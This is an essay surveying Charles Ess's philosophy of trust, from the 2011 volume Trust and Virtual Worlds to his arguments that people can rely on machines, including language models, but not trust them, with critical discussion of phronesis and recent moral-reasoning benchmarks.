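# Charles Ess on trust in virtual worlds, online relationships and machines

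## The 2011 book and the ideas it works with

Charles Ess is a philosopher and media scholar, professor emeritus at the University of Oslo, who writes on the ethics of digital communication. Much of his work concerns trust between people and how it changes when they communicate through computers. He holds that human trust arises from having a body, being vulnerable and meeting others face to face. From this he infers that online communication strains trust, and that people can rely on machines but cannot trust them. In 2011 he and the Norwegian philosopher May Thorseth edited *Trust and Virtual Worlds*, a collection that contains early versions of some of these ideas, along with chapters by philosophers who held different views.

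Ess came to the subject of trust through research on computer-mediated communication, the study of how people talk, work and form groups over networks. He edited a volume of philosophical essays on it in 1996, and with Fay Sudweeks he founded a biennial conference series on culture, technology and communication. *Trust and new communication technologies* (Ess 2010) is his article closest to the book in date and subject, and its order of topics reflects this background. It describes notable failures of trust in the history of online communication before sorting philosophers' accounts of what trust is.

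Thorseth directed the Programme for Applied Ethics at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology in Trondheim. *Curriculum vitae for May Thorseth* lists a 2007 workshop there on Kant and new technology and a 2008 workshop on trust relations. In 2008 she and Ess also edited a special issue of the journal *Ethics and Information Technology* on Kant and computer ethics. Two later contributors to the book, Annamaria Carusi and Bjørn Myskja, published articles on trust in the same journal that year. *Trust in Technology*, by another contributor, Taddeo, introduced a 2010 journal issue that carried Ess's article and a reply by the Australian philosopher John Weckert, who also has a chapter in the book. So several of the contributors already knew each other's positions.

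In *Trust and Virtual Worlds*, Ess and Thorseth (2011) asked their contributors how far virtual environments challenge trust and how far they foster it. They had in mind especially "Web 2.0", sites such as social networks whose users supply the content. Their question presupposes that there is some trust online to be strengthened or weakened. Weckert (2010), in *Comments on "Trust and new communication technologies"*, observed that early writers had instead asked whether online trust was possible at all, while later ones such as Ess asked how the new technologies affect trust in general.

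### The nine chapters

The publisher, Peter Lang, presents the volume as the first collection wholly on the philosophy of trust and virtual worlds. The claim is narrow, since journals were publishing whole issues on related subjects at the time. The book has an introduction and nine chapters in three parts, which cover concepts, trust in online environments, and two applied problems.

The joint introduction has been unusually important to Ess's later work. In *Trust and Information and Communication Technologies*, Ess (2020) names it and two of his own articles from 2010 as the places where he and Thorseth first worked out the "philosophical anthropology", or general account of what human beings are, behind his account of trust. Their account starts from the body. Because people have bodies, they are open to harm and depend on one another, and because they both reason and feel, trusting someone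 draws on both capacities. If that is right, one can ask how much of a person any medium conveys to someone else.

Ess's own chapter, "Self, Community, and Ethics in Digital Mediatized Worlds", opens the part on concepts. Media scholars call societies "mediatized" when media shape their institutions and personal ties. Judging by its title, the chapter belongs to a line of thought he was pursuing in those years. In a 2010 position paper on information ethics, Ess described a shift from "atomic" to "relational" selves and asked whether print culture was giving way to "secondary orality", the speech-like communication that electronic media bring back. He discussed the embodied self and the prospects of liberal democracy in a conference paper that Carlsson (2010) published in *Nordicom Information* 32 (2-3).

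Ess later restated the argument, referring back to that conference paper. He argues that writing preserves people's words so they can reread them, which makes the self something a person can examine and work on. Print spread this habit from the Reformation onwards and helped to form the modern idea of the individual as rational and self-governing. Modern rights to privacy and democratic government presuppose such individuals. Digital networks, by contrast, encourage people to understand themselves through their relationships. If those relationships came to make up the whole self, there would be no individual left for these rights to protect.

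The argument relies most on its historical step, which is also the easiest to doubt. Print arrived together with Protestant theology, growing cities and new kinds of trade, so it is hard to say how much it contributed to modern individualism. But the political worry does not depend on this history. Whatever produced the self-governing individual, a society that stopped valuing such individuals would have less reason to protect their privacy or count their votes.

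The two other conceptual chapters are about terminology. Marianne Richter examines "virtual reality" and "virtual actuality" as technical terms, and *Virtual entities, environments, worlds and reality* (Søraker, 2011) proposes definitions and a classification of the things named in its title.

Four philosophers then write about trust itself. Mariarosaria Taddeo discusses the role of e-trust in systems of cooperating programs. The journal editorial *The case for e-trust* defines e-trust as trust that develops in digital contexts or involves artificial agents, meaning programs or robots that act with some independence. Weckert asks whether people can trust software agents, Carusi writes about trust where the virtual and the physical blend, and Myskja writes about trust and lying.

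The applied part has two chapters. Litska Strikwerda argues that virtual child pornography does moral harm. Here, as elsewhere in the ethics of virtual environments, people may say that what happens in a simulation harms nobody. Søraker and Brey (2014), in *Virtual Environments*, answer this general objection by separating effects that stay inside the simulation from effects outside it, and they count changes in the user's own dispositions and feelings among the outside effects.

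Thorseth's closing chapter, "Virtuality and Trust in Broadened Thinking Online", concerns democratic deliberation, in which citizens reach decisions by exchanging reasons. Her earlier work started from Kant's idea of enlarged thinking, that a person judges well when she sets aside her own circumstances and considers the matter from the standpoint of others. Kant linked this to reflective judgment, which starts with a particular case and looks for a general idea that fits it, rather than starting with a rule. Suppose a woman opposes a refugee hostel on her street and then reads, on a local forum, an account by someone who has lived in one. She may still oppose the hostel, but she now has to consider the experience of someone whose life she had not imagined.

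Online discussion can supply many more such standpoints than a town meeting, but they come from people she cannot see, so she has to trust them. If she assumes that an account is invented, it does nothing to broaden her thinking. Thorseth had been working on this promise and difficulty for some years, and lists papers on worldwide deliberation online (2006), enlarged thinking online (2008), and whether global communication online might work against fundamentalist knowledge offline (2011).

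### Disagreement and reception

The book's different approaches cohere only partly, though the editors hope on the back cover that they "may nonetheless cohere into a reasonably comprehensive account of trust". The back-cover text, which Ess posted to a mailing list of internet researchers, describes the four chapters on trust as showing how online environments may *enhance* it. Weckert goes further, arguing that some software is or will be independent enough for people to trust it in the proper sense. Ess has come to reject that conclusion.

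Ess himself has also become less optimistic about trust online. In the 2010 article, he presented three arguments for it and three "vicious circles" that count against it, added further reasons for optimism, and ended with a hard question about social networking sites. Ten years later, he discussed predictive policing and fake news as cases where the challenges to trust online are "severely, perhaps fatally problematic".

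There is little record of how the book was received. PhilArchive lists two later works that cite Søraker's chapter, one from 2012 and one from 2022 on the metaverse, though such indexes miss many citations. The book's main later use has been in arguments among its own contributors. Taddeo and Weckert were both on the programme of a 2013 workshop in Oslo. In his invitation to the workshop, circulated by Simon (2013) in *Whom and what can you trust in online / mediated environments?*, Ess asked whether artificial agents might be capable of practical wisdom, and how anyone would know whether to trust them. When he returned to these topics in 2020, he cited the joint introduction and Weckert's chapter, but not his own.

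### The basic concepts, and when Ess came to them

Ess's fullest statement on trust is that 2020 chapter, which appeared in *The Routledge Handbook of Trust and Philosophy*. It is the best guide to his concepts but a poor one to what he thought in 2011, because it includes "later enhancements" to the view of the person that he developed with Thorseth. He distinguishes the enhancements from the earlier view, and his references help date the ideas. The emphasis on body, vulnerability and feeling goes back to 2010 and 2011. Practical wisdom was already among the book's keywords, but he cites work from 2014 onwards for the argument that computers probably cannot reproduce it. He also relies on publications from 2014 for the label "relational autonomy", although he was writing about relational selves by 2010.

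**Trust**, in his sense, is a risk that one person takes on another, counting on them to respond with care and respect while knowing that they are free not to. A couple who leave their baby with a new sitter can ask for references, but they still have to go out without knowing how the evening will go. If they knew for certain, they would not need to trust the sitter. Someone who climbs a ladder only relies on it, because they count on it to hold without supposing that it has a choice.

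**Vulnerability** is the exposure to harm, and the dependence on others, that comes with a mortal body, as with a patient under anaesthetic. Ess thinks everyone is vulnerable, because people begin life unable to survive alone and never entirely outgrow their need for others. He therefore thinks people often cannot avoid the risk in trust. The couple might manage without a sitter, but not without doctors, neighbours and strangers who stop at red lights.

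**Phronesis** is Aristotle's word for practical wisdom, the ability to judge what a situation calls for when no rule settles it. For example, a friend may ask what you think of her novel the night before she sends it to a publisher. You have reason to be both honest and kind, and no further rule ranks the two. Ess's (2010) book review, *Miguel Sicart, The Ethics of Computer Games*, described phronesis as needing long, embodied experience as well as rational reflection. The 2020 chapter adds that such judgment includes freely choosing which norm applies and involves learning from mistakes. Ess's model is the ship's pilot in Plato, who corrects course. Trust calls for the same ability, since one has to judge whether a particular person is trustworthy in a particular matter, as when a man sensibly trusts his brother with his house keys but not his secrets.

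**Relational autonomy** is the view that people govern themselves and are also formed by their relationships. A woman offered a job abroad while her father is ill, for example, cannot reason about the job as though being his daughter were not part of who she is, but the decision is still hers. Ess uses the idea to avoid two views he rejects. The first, which he traces to Thomas Hobbes, treats individuals as separate atoms who only later enter relationships. The second treats a person as nothing beyond her place in the family and the group, so that a wish to be left alone looks shameful. In *At the intersections between internet studies* (Ess, 2012), he had also argued for accounts that find autonomy "through, rather than against, embodiment", opposing an older hope of becoming free by escaping the body.

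Søraker and Brey use the term **virtual world** for a computer-generated interactive environment in which users appear as figures called avatars and can interact with each other. An online role-playing game such as *World of Warcraft* is an example. A single-player flight simulator is a virtual environment but not a virtual world, and a 3D film is neither, because the audience cannot act in it. A virtual world does not require a headset. An ordinary social network is not a virtual world by this definition, so the book's question about Web 2.0 covers more than its title does.

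Something virtual can still be real. Søraker and Brey point out that a virtual currency can be as real as any other, since money depends on what people accept as money. Cases involving injury are harder. Sando (2010), in *Play and virtuality*, discusses a 1993 incident in LambdaMOO, a text-only virtual world. One user ran a program that made other people's characters appear to perform sexual acts while the rest of the room watched. Nobody was physically touched, but the victims described it as rape. The members argued for days over a penalty, and an administrator finally deleted the offender's character. Sando quotes Søraker's explanation that some users spend years building up a trustworthy character to make up for the lack of physical presence, and that one such episode can ruin it. If Søraker is right, these people had come to trust each other without meeting, which anyone who ties trust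 to bodily presence has to explain.

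## Why Ess ties trust to meeting in person, and what this means online

Ess has an argument for why trust like that between the members of LambdaMOO should be hard to build. He takes most of it from the Danish philosopher and theologian Knud Ejler Løgstrup, whose book *The Ethical Demand* appeared in 1956, and he reads Løgstrup partly through a 2008 article by Myskja. As Ess presents it in his 2020 chapter, the argument runs roughly as follows:

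1. People have bodies, so others can harm them, and they depend on others to survive.
2. Trusting someone is therefore a risk, because nobody can know for certain that the other person will respond with care and respect.
3. When people have not met someone at first hand, they tend to fall back on prejudgments that divide the world into "us" and "them".
4. These prejudgments normally give way when the two meet in person.
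5. Most online contact is not a meeting of this kind.
6. So trust is harder to build online than face to face.

The points about bodies and risk apply to face-to-face conversation as much as to email. The case against trust online therefore depends on what Ess adds about prejudgment and meeting in person.

### Løgstrup's account of trust

For Løgstrup, trusting someone means laying oneself open to her, which puts part of one's life in her hands. McMullin, in *Trust in the World*, explains how Løgstrup gets from this to a moral demand. Suppose a man lost in a strange city at night asks a passer-by the way. For a moment she has power over him, since she could send him anywhere, and Løgstrup thinks she ought to use that power for his good. She ought to do so even though the man cannot claim her help as he could claim repayment of a loan, and he has no guarantee that she will. Trying to get such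 guarantees by cataloguing and managing what other people do shows mistrust.

Løgstrup also holds that people normally meet each other with trust. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that they fall back on prejudice, unless "meet" means meeting in person. People would then trust those in front of them but prejudge those they only hear about. For example, a football supporter may despise a rival club's fans for years and then share his sandwiches with one on a stranded train. Ess has more serious prejudices in mind, such as racism, xenophobia and sexism.

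Myskja compared this picture with Kant's, in which mistrust is part of human nature. Kant's ethics still supports trust, because nobody could consistently make its opposites, deception and coercion, a rule for everyone. A lie, for example, works only where people generally expect the truth. Myskja thought online contact created new problems for trust because it is disembodied. He also saw a political harm, since people increasingly need the internet to take full part in a liberal democracy.

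### Whether meeting overcomes prejudice

Ess quotes Myskja's claim that prejudgments "will normally break down in the presence of the other", but there are exceptions. Many colonial families lived alongside their servants for decades and went on believing them inferior. The servants had to take orders and could not safely answer back. The terms on which people meet may therefore matter at least as much as meeting in person. If so, two strangers who subtitle films together online, as equals, may lose more of their prejudices than a landlord and tenant who meet every month on the doorstep.

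The claim about absence has exceptions too, because text can hide traits that trigger prejudice. Cocking and Matthews (2000), in *Unreal Friends?*, are sceptical about friendship by text, but they grant that it helps people who are very shy or have difficulty speaking, because they can join a conversation without their disability intruding on it. Text does not remove every occasion for prejudice, though. Ess points to 1996 research by Susan Herring that showed how hard it is to disguise one's gender in writing.

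National surveys also cast doubt on the idea that people generally expect the worst of those they have not met. Ess cites figures published in 2014 from the World Values and European Values Surveys. Some 76% of Danes and 75.1% of Norwegians agreed that "most people can be trusted", compared with 35.1% of Americans, which put the United States 23rd. Respondents had never met most of the people they were judging. The figures are too old to show how much people trust each other today.

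Danes and Americans are equally embodied, so something else must explain the gap in trust between them. Ess accepts that trust varies with culture, and says that in Scandinavia it is largely in place before any particular encounter. But agreeing with a survey question about trust carries no risk, and a Dane who agrees might still refuse to lend a stranger her car.

### Is meeting often required, or always?

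Ess describes the importance of meeting in person inconsistently. When he lists the obstacles to trust online, he calls embodied co-presence, or being physically present to one another, "often the requisite condition" for overcoming prejudgments. A few pages later, arguing that policing software cannot take part in relationships of trust, he invokes the co-presence that Løgstrup highlighted as "necessary for establishing and sustaining relationships of trust". The first claim allows that some people will manage without meeting, while the second implies that nobody can trust a person she has only ever written to.

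Suppose Joan and Marta, who live in different countries, join a mailing list for people whose husbands have dementia. They write to each other most nights for three years, but never speak or exchange photographs. One night Joan writes that she sometimes wishes her husband would die. Marta could copy this to the list, where Joan's sister would read it, but she keeps it to herself, as Joan had hoped.

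This seems to meet every condition in Ess's definition of trust. Joan takes a risk, Marta is free to let her down, and Joan counts on Marta's care rather than on some penalty. If trust often but not always requires co-presence, theirs is an unusual but genuine case of it. Anyone who thinks co-presence is always necessary has to explain what Joan and Marta lack.

Cocking and Matthews offer the most developed answer, though their subject is close friendship rather than trust. They think that forming a close friendship by text alone is "psychologically impossible", even when both people are sincere, because friends come to know and shape each other partly through things that neither chose to reveal. In one of their examples, a person has three deadlocks on the front door and considers this merely prudent. A visiting friend will notice the fussing over the locks and may comment on it, but someone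 who knows the owner only through text won't hear about it, because the owner doesn't think there is anything to mention.

Cocking and Matthews consider the objection that two people could make up for this by conscientiously reporting their failings, moods and reactions. They reply that such "diligent disclosers" still could not report what they do not know about themselves. Reporting also changes the thing reported. When a friend makes a sarcastic remark, rolling one's eyes can be a playful answer, but a written account of doing so is laborious and may not seem sincere. They leave open whether people could become friends over video.

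They are probably right about what text leaves out, though they overstate how much control writers have over what they reveal. In three years Marta will have noticed that Joan writes at four in the morning and changes the subject whenever her son comes up. Gaps in what people know of each other limit trust but don't rule it out. Joan would be unwise to leave her husband with Marta for a weekend, because she has no idea how Marta behaves when she is tired and a frail man refuses to eat. But she has good grounds for trusting Marta with a secret. Ess himself says that people judge whom to trust in a particular context.

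Another answer is that Joan and Marta are not physically vulnerable to each other. *Sociality and embodiment* (Osler and Zahavi, 2022) discusses the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who held that without a sense of shared vulnerability the whole experience feels unreal. Marta cannot hit Joan, and Joan can end the contact by closing her laptop, but Marta could still ruin Joan's relationship with her sister by forwarding one message. The victims in LambdaMOO also felt that their injury was real.

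This case is compatible with the weaker claim but not the stronger one. Ess could reconcile the two claims by distinguishing actual meeting from the capacity to meet. Trust might require a partner who *could* be present, someone with a body and a life that can go badly, while actual meeting is only the usual way of overcoming prejudice. Marta is such a partner, unlike policing software. Ess does not draw this distinction in the chapter, but it would let him keep his view of machines without denying that Joan trusts Marta.

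### What different media convey

In his 2010 article, Ess took up objections to trust online that came especially from virtue ethics, which asks what character traits a good life needs, and from phenomenology, which studies how people experience the world as embodied beings. Distrust can also reinforce itself, because people who are wary of strangers reveal little, which keeps others wary of them. Trust can reinforce itself too. If one member of Joan's mailing list writes frankly and gets a kind answer, others may take the same risk.

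In his published comment, Weckert agreed with Ess that "affordance" is a central issue. An affordance is an action that a thing makes easy, such as sitting on a low wall. An anonymous comment box makes it easy to insult someone and disappear, while a mailing list with stable names and an archive makes it easy to see how a person has behaved over several years. A single verdict on trust online is unlikely to fit both.

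Ess thinks people remain embodied when they go online. In a 2012 article, he stressed the continuity between a person's online and offline selves. In 2020, he wrote that people almost inevitably "bring our body with us", borrowing a joke by the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser. He also cited research in which honesty about one's embodied self helped build trust in online communities. He thought voices and faces on video calls helped trust, but that the mass of text and anonymous comment more than offset them.

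That balance has changed for many people since the Covid-19 pandemic, when video calls became an ordinary way of meeting. Osler and Zahavi observe that a caller usually attends to her friend rather than to the screen, and can hear excitement in his voice. But she sees only his head and shoulders, cannot make eye contact, and cannot hug him if he cries. In a room she could move closer to see or hear him better, but on a call the equipment limits what she can see and hear. They conclude that online encounters are forms of social life in their own right, neither equivalent to meeting in person nor simply a replacement for it. Torbjørnsen and Hipólito are more hopeful in *Widening the screen*, where they call audiovisual contact a minimal form of embodiment and argue that people can learn to develop empathy through it.

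Even if meeting in person is the standard, trust does not always grow as a medium conveys more of the body. A teenager may tell a helpline by text what he could never say on camera. A manager who makes her staff keep their cameras on all day sees more of them, but they may reasonably conclude that she does not trust them. In such cases, how well the medium suits the relationship matters more than how much of the body it conveys, and choosing a suitable medium is a way of showing care.

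Kølle (2026), in *Levinas's Ethics in the Age of Social Media*, gives a more recent argument for meeting in person. The philosopher Emmanuel Levinas held that responsibility begins when another person faces us, and by "face" he meant something that no description can capture. Kølle argues that social media turn people into profiles, which encourage users to look for likeness rather than encounter someone different. This is plausible for a dating app, where a user may judge a hundred photographs in an evening. It fits Joan and Marta less well, because Marta has never seen Joan's eyes, and Levinas remarked that the best way to encounter someone is not even to notice the colour of their eyes.

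### How strangers come to trust each other online

Pettit (2004) argued that the internet gives people new opportunities to rely on each other, but generally not to trust each other, at least when they are otherwise strangers. He noted that much of its appeal is that people can take on different personas. A stranger who can change his name has little to lose by cheating. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum (2001) had already listed missing identities, missing personal characteristics and inscrutable contexts as obstacles to trust online.

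However, many online identities last. Turilli, Vaccaro and Taddeo (2010), in *The case of online trust*, argue that people can trust an online identity if it persists and they have enough information to assess its reputation. Marta's three years of letters would meet this test, unlike a new account with no history. But some online trust does not depend on reputation. De Laat (2005), in *Trusting Virtual Trust*, observed that members of some mailing lists share intimate matters, confident that somebody will respond in kind. Writing to many people at once makes this easier, because the writer does not depend on any one of them to answer.

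Ess takes up Carusi's work on scientists who have to trust results they cannot check. Carusi studied biologists, computer scientists and mathematicians who collaborated online using images of their data. She draws on Kant's idea of a shared sense, or *sensus communis*, which involves feeling as well as reason. Kant thought that when people judge something beautiful, they assume others can respond the same way. If a biologist and a mathematician look at an image of a simulated organ and find the same region odd, they have some common ground, which lets them begin to trust each other on matters that only one of them understands.

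This shows how a group can start to build trust without meeting in person, but not how people with nothing in common could do so. Ess says the scientists already share a framework before they communicate. Research colleagues also tend to have professional reputations to protect. An attractive image can still mislead them by making a weak model look convincing.

Füllbrunn, Richwien and Sadrieh (2011), in *Trust and Trustworthiness in Anonymous Virtual Worlds*, tested trust between strangers in Second Life, a virtual world without set goals. They adapted the trust game, an experiment from economics. In the standard version, one player decides how much money to send to another, the experimenter triples it, and the recipient decides how much to return. If the sender risks 10 and the recipient splits the resulting 30 evenly, each has 15, but the recipient can keep everything. One person can have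 several identities in Second Life, so they designed their version to remove that problem. They also ran a comparison on a university campus.

In Second Life, players sent significantly less than those on campus, but recipients returned significantly more on average. Füllbrunn and colleagues suggest that people in a young society test each other cautiously, while recipients are generous to build a trustworthy environment. The low investment fits Ess's expectation that people hold back from strangers online. The high returns are evidence against assuming that strangers online deserve less trust. However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of meeting in person, because the two groups may differ in many other ways. Sending money also does not show that the sender expects care and respect.

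Familiarity seems to protect trust. Taddeo summarises a survey of internet users by Cheshire, Antin, Cook and Churchill, which found that online fraud affected people's trust in websites generally but not their trust in sites they often visited. In Ess's terms, confidence in a website is closer to reliance than to trust, but the finding suggests that a history of good dealings can partly take the place of meeting in person.

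Websites can also reduce the need for trust by removing the risk. *Online Trust, Trustworthiness, or Assurance?* draws on experiments to warn against relying too heavily on security in place of trust between people. If a marketplace refunds every disappointed buyer, buyers risk nothing on the seller and have less occasion to find out whether the seller is honest. Most buyers will sensibly take the refund, but more is lost when people apply the same approach to everything. Ess cites the philosopher Shannon Vallor, who criticises a data company's chief executive for promising "more truth, and fewer things taken on faith". Løgstrup would see in this promise the wish to catalogue and manage other people.

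### Fake news and trust in the media

Ess's main example of fake news is the 2016 elections in the United States, where people manipulated online information in ways that most readers could not see. A comment may come from a neighbour, a paid troll or a program, and a reader who cannot tell which has no particular person to trust or distrust. Ess fears for democracy because citizens increasingly argue about politics online.

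The lack of personal meetings explains little of the loss of trust in the media, since newspaper readers rarely met reporters before the internet either. Ess's own evidence suggests economic and institutional causes. He quotes Vallor, who attributes the collapse of trust to changes in the media industry's economic model, and adds that trust has stayed much higher in the Nordic countries, which treat public media as a public good. This comparison cannot establish the cause, because people in those countries also trust one another more, and a trusting public may sustain good broadcasters rather than the other way round. Either way, Danes trust newsreaders they will never meet.

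## Why Ess says machines can be relied on but not trusted

A newsreader, as a person, can choose whether to tell the truth, but a ladder can't make choices, so in Ess's terms people only rely on it. If a rotten rung breaks, the climber may be furious with the shop that sold the ladder, but she would be mistaken to feel betrayed by the ladder.

Most philosophers treat trust as reliance plus something else, but they disagree about what that is. In his 2020 chapter, Ess traces the discussion to a 1986 paper by the philosopher Annette Baier, whose strongly moral account of trust confines it to relationships between human beings. Weckert drew on Baier and stressed that one party chooses whether to trust and the other chooses whether to honour that trust. Two contributors to the 2011 book nevertheless allowed for trust involving machines. Taddeo left this kind of choice out of the account, while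 Weckert argued that some machines have it.

### Taddeo's account of trust between programs

Taddeo, in *Modelling trust in artificial agents*, describes programs that buy and sell on a network. Before a purchase, the buying program divides the seller's past successes at similar tasks by its attempts. If the result is above a threshold, the buyer delegates the task without supervising it. With a threshold of 0.95, a seller with 97 successes in 100 sales would pass. A newcomer with no record may still trade, but without e-trust. Taddeo compares the two programs to Robinson Crusoe and Friday, who deal with each other before they trust each other.

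For Taddeo, e-trust is a property of such a transaction rather than a separate bond between the two programs. She writes the purchase of a good *g* by A from B as P(A, B, g), and e-trust as T(P(A, B, g)), because trusting a seller to deliver does not mean trusting him to be a good lawyer. The property is that the buyer saves effort, which she measures as *y* = (1 − 2*x*)³, where *x* is the share of its resources that the buyer uses. A buyer that uses none has an e-trust level of 1, one that uses half has 0, and one that uses everything has −1, which is complete distrust. Taddeo stipulates this curve rather than deriving it. It would mismeasure trust between people wherever someone has no means of checking. A prisoner, for example, uses no resources to supervise his guards, so he would score 1 even if he distrusted them.

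The account has strengths. It explains what trust is for, since a society whose members had to check everything would get very little done, and it gives an exact test that requires no guesses about mental states. Taddeo also applies a more general version of it to people. In one of her examples, a woman trusts a bank because she has read reviews, met an employee and seen her bills paid on time. In another, a gullible man picks a bank at random to avoid having to think about it. Both count as trusting because they delegate without supervising. Taddeo also says that the Chicago police trust a camera network to recognise dangerous situations.

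Ess reports that Taddeo regards trust between machines as limited compared with trust between people, which also involves feeling. To that extent, she and Ess differ only over whether to call it "trust". They do disagree about the Chicago police, who in Ess's terms rely on their cameras but do not trust them.

*The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 5)* (2021) describes an objection by Ryan that gives a reason to side with Ess. In purely rational accounts, Ryan argues, trust is a prediction based on past performance, regardless of motive. On such an account, women could trust a sexist boss as long as his record was good. If he behaves well only because he fears a lawsuit, they can count on him only while that fear lasts. Taddeo's general definition of trust leaves open how people assess each other, so it could take motives into account. But programs of the kind she describes have no motives,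 so people can judge them only by their track record, which is also how they decide whether to rely on a ladder.

### Weckert on software that can choose

Weckert disagrees with Ess more directly, because he accepts that trust requires choice on both sides. According to Ess, Weckert claims that a device with enough human-like autonomy could make that choice.

The argument is most persuasive when software acts without specific instructions. Suppose a program is negotiating the sale of a widow's house, and the buyer's program offers a quick deal in exchange for disclosing the lowest price she would accept. Nobody has told the widow's program whether to disclose the figure, so its response depends on how it weighs her interests against a fast sale. A ladder never has to make such a choice. People trust at least some human estate agents without first settling whether genes and upbringing fix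 how they weigh such things, which is a reply to the objection that design and training fix how the program weighs them.

Ess answers by separating "artificial autonomy" from complete human autonomy of the kind Jean-Paul Sartre described, in which people are always free to decide what to make of themselves. This sets the standard very high. Anyone who doubts that human beings have such freedom would have to conclude that nobody can trust anybody. Ess therefore needs a more specific difference between people and machines, and he finds it mainly in phronesis. His reply to Weckert can be put in five steps:

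1. Trust requires that both parties can choose.
2. Choosing in this sense takes phronesis.
3. Computers probably cannot fully reproduce phronesis.
4. Computers also lack first-person consciousness, genuine emotion and a human body.
5. So people can choose to rely on machines, but not to trust them.

### Does honouring trust take practical wisdom?

Ess says that choosing to trust someone, or to fulfil her trust, involves judging whether she is trustworthy. This is truer of the couple who hire a babysitter than of the sitter. They have to judge whether she is trustworthy, but she can look after the baby well without judging their character. She does need to judge what to do if the baby runs a temperature and the parents' phones are off. The case for phronesis (practical wisdom) is therefore stronger if it rests on the fact that no instructions cover everything that may happen.

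Even then, requiring phronesis (practical wisdom) for trust may be too strict. Aristotle thought the young do not yet have it, but many parents trust a sixteen-year-old to look after a baby for an evening. Groff and Symons, in *Is AI Capable of Aristotelian Full Moral Virtue?*, grant for the sake of argument that training could give a machine the morals of a "nice teenager", who means well and copes with familiar situations but cannot tell when to break a rule. They would not let such a machine, or a teenager, make high-risk decisions in war or medicine. But lacking full practical wisdom seems to limit what people can trust someone *with*, rather than rule out trust altogether.

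Ess says his conditions for trust set "a very high bar" and are useful partly because they bring out the sharpest possible contrast with machines. That is a reasonable way to explain a difference, but it leaves open whether a machine might qualify for lesser kinds of trust.

### Could a machine acquire it?

Ess has worded his doubts that machines can have phronesis, or practical judgment, in different ways over the years. In a 2016 conference abstract, *Phronēsis, Love, and "Complete Sex"*, he wrote that phronesis, consciousness and genuine emotion "remain computationally intractable". In 2020 he wrote that computers "likely" cannot fully reproduce phronesis. In his most recent statement, a January 2025 essay for the collection *Being Human in 2035*, Ess (2025) wrote that AI systems, "at least as currently designed and implemented", cannot fully replicate such judgment. The essay discusses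 large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

Ess's main reason is that phronesis does not work by deduction from rules. This counts against a program that looks up each case in a list of moral rules, but it is much less clear that it counts against a language model. Every step of the model's arithmetic follows a rule, but none of those rules is about honesty or kindness, just as the chemistry of a judge's brain is not about contract law. A mechanism can therefore follow rules at one level and still produce judgments that are not deduced from moral rules.

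There is some evidence that this happens. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) cites research suggesting that models acquire moral abstractions from statistical learning without explicit moral instruction. Some developers also aim for judgment. The Prindle Institute quotes a document about the AI model Claude in which its developer, Anthropic, says the company prefers "cultivating good values and judgment over strict rules and decision procedures". Stating this aim does not show that training achieves it.

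Groff and Symons argue against having machines learn from examples as well as against giving them rules. Doctors who share out a scarce treatment must weigh respect for the individual patient against fairness to everyone else. If engineers train a machine on examples of both values, something must still determine which value comes first in a given case. If that is a further set of examples, the same question arises about how to rank those.

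This regress arises for people too. An experienced doctor learned to rank the two values from cases, colleagues and mistakes, not from a special lesson in ranking, and at some point she simply judges. If experience can end the regress for her, Groff and Symons have to explain why training could not end it for a machine. They answer that phronesis is a power whose exercise no regular pattern can describe. Readers who think that brains work by regular causes will not be convinced.

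### What recent tests of moral judgment found

In 2025 Chiu and colleagues published MoReBench, a set of moral dilemmas for testing language models. For each dilemma, philosophers listed the points that a good analysis should cover, and an automated judge checked the models' answers against the list. Even leading models did surprisingly badly, covering around 60–75% of the listed points.

Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, argue that the test underrated the models because the philosophers had written lists while the models had to write essays. When Zhu and Lazar asked three leading models for lists, these covered between 83.6% and 89% of the philosophers' points. They then compared lists from eleven models with the philosophers' lists on the hundred cases that looked most favourable to the philosophers, and counted 5,748 points that only the models raised and 2,542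 that only the philosophers raised.

These results are impressive, but listing relevant points is not the same as judging. Much of phronesis, or practical wisdom, lies in seeing which of twenty relevant points should decide the case. A very small model, Llama 3.2 3B, captured 81.2% of the philosophers' points when it wrote a list but scored only 54.4% when it wrote an analysis. Few people would credit a model of that size with practical wisdom, so a good list must be weak evidence of it.

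Other findings are less favourable. Zhu and Lazar cite 2026 work by Shaw and colleagues in which irrelevant emotional details shifted models' moral judgments by more than 30%, even in cases with little ambiguity. They also cite a 2025 study by Rezaei and colleagues in which models did far worse than people at understanding social norms in first-person video. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier result on dilemmas for self-driving cars, in which larger models agreed closely with people's average preferences. But the models gave almost absolute answers where people's were graded, whereas a wise judge would know which cases are close.

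Irrelevant details also sway people, and Aristotle thought phronesis was rare. Still, the studies broadly support what Ess wrote in 2025 about systems as currently designed. They offer much less support for the idea that computation itself is the obstacle, because the same models do well or badly depending on the task and how researchers phrase the question.

### Artificial phronesis

Some philosophers who share Ess's view of what machines lack treat this lack as a design problem. Sullins, in *Artificial Phronesis and the Social Robot*, argues that designers will have to solve it if they want robots to take part in daily life. Any situation of real consequence comes up only once in a lifetime, so past cases never fully settle what to do. Sullins looks for a possible solution in the work of the American philosopher John Dewey, who tried to explain practical wisdom as a natural capacity. If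 Dewey succeeded, humans might not be the only agents capable of practical wisdom, and Sullins asks whether social robots could have it too.

Groff and Symons reply that artificial phronesis faces the problem it is supposed to solve, because no code works the way phronesis does. In *Artificial Phronēsis as a Regulative Ideal in Robot Ethics*, Vallor says she thinks nobody will build it in the foreseeable future, but that it can serve as an ideal to design towards and a corrective to crude approaches. The designers of a hospital robot, for example, might ask what a wise nurse would notice when a patient refuses his medicine, and conclude that the robot should fetch a nurse. This would improve the robot without making it wise, and the patient would have no more reason than before to trust it in Ess's sense.

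### Consciousness and a body

Even if a machine came to judge as well as a wise person, Ess would still deny that anyone could trust it, because it would have no first-person consciousness. By this he means an awareness of being a self, with feelings and choices to reflect on.

Consciousness seems a better ground than phronesis, or practical judgment, for Ess's conclusion that machines can be relied on but not trusted. Trust in his sense is a bet on another's care and respect. Good judgment is enough for many purposes, such as advising a man on whether to tell his brother about a diagnosis, and the advice is no worse if its source feels nothing. But if a machine gives him every response a caring friend would and experiences nothing, he gets the benefits of care without anyone caring about him, however good the machine's judgment becomes.

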